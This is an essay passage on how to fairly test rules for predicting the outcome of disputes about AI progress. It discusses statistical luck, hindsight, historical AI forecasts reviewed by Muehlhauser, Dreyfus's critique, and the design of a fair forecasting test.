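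Testing several rules makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck. A rule that picked winners by coin toss would have a 9% chance of getting at least seven of nine disputes right. With six such rules, each using its own tosses, the chance that at least one would do that well is 43%.

These calculations assume that the disputes are independent, but they aren't. Hinton took part in three of them and Lake in two. The three clear successes of "back learning" all came from training neural networks by gradient descent, so they are closer to one success than to three.

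Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who writes a rule after learning the results can adjust it until it fits. Adding "except in medicine" to the rule "back learning" would remove its only failure. That exception would be easy to defend, since hospitals are cautious and mistakes there can kill people, but nobody had proposed it in 2016.

Upsets get retold more often, so "follow the experts" probably works better in general than it does in the table. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that retelling had also exaggerated some old forecasts. Simon's best-known line, from 1960, is that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. Minsky denied making the most extreme forecast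 attributed to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. It comes from a 1970 magazine article full of errors, including Alan Turing's first name given as Ronald.

A more representative source, a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, shows more moderate expectations in that period. Only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser also examined 65 of the forecasts collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. About 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews, so researchers with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

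The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and most of the field ignored or misrepresented him. Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that he would have found the report convincing at the time, but he might instead have dismissed it because a philosopher was criticising prestigious computer scientists. He admitted that he could never know, since he had read it already knowing how the next 50 years went. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. His claim about those methods holds up well, but a reader who took him literally would have expected far too little of computers.

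### What a fair test would need

A fair test would begin with disputes whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Researchers could take every public bet about AI registered in a given year, including the obscure ones, and fix the wording of the rules for predicting the winner before any of the bets ended. People who had not written the rules would record which side each rule favoured, and neutral judges would later decide who won. Bets that never reached a result would stay in the count, because leaving them out makes the rule "distrust 'impossible'" look more accurate than it is.

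The test would also need many more cases. Researchers would need about 50 independent disputes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rule that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss. They might struggle to find that many, since a single advance in language models can decide dozens of bets at once. Including disputes from other technologies would help, though a rule that works for batteries may not work for AI.

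The 2022 tournament will provide some of this evidence when its next set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the experts will outscore the superforecasters on this question by about 3.2 bits. Otherwise, the superforecasters will score higher by about 0.12 bits.
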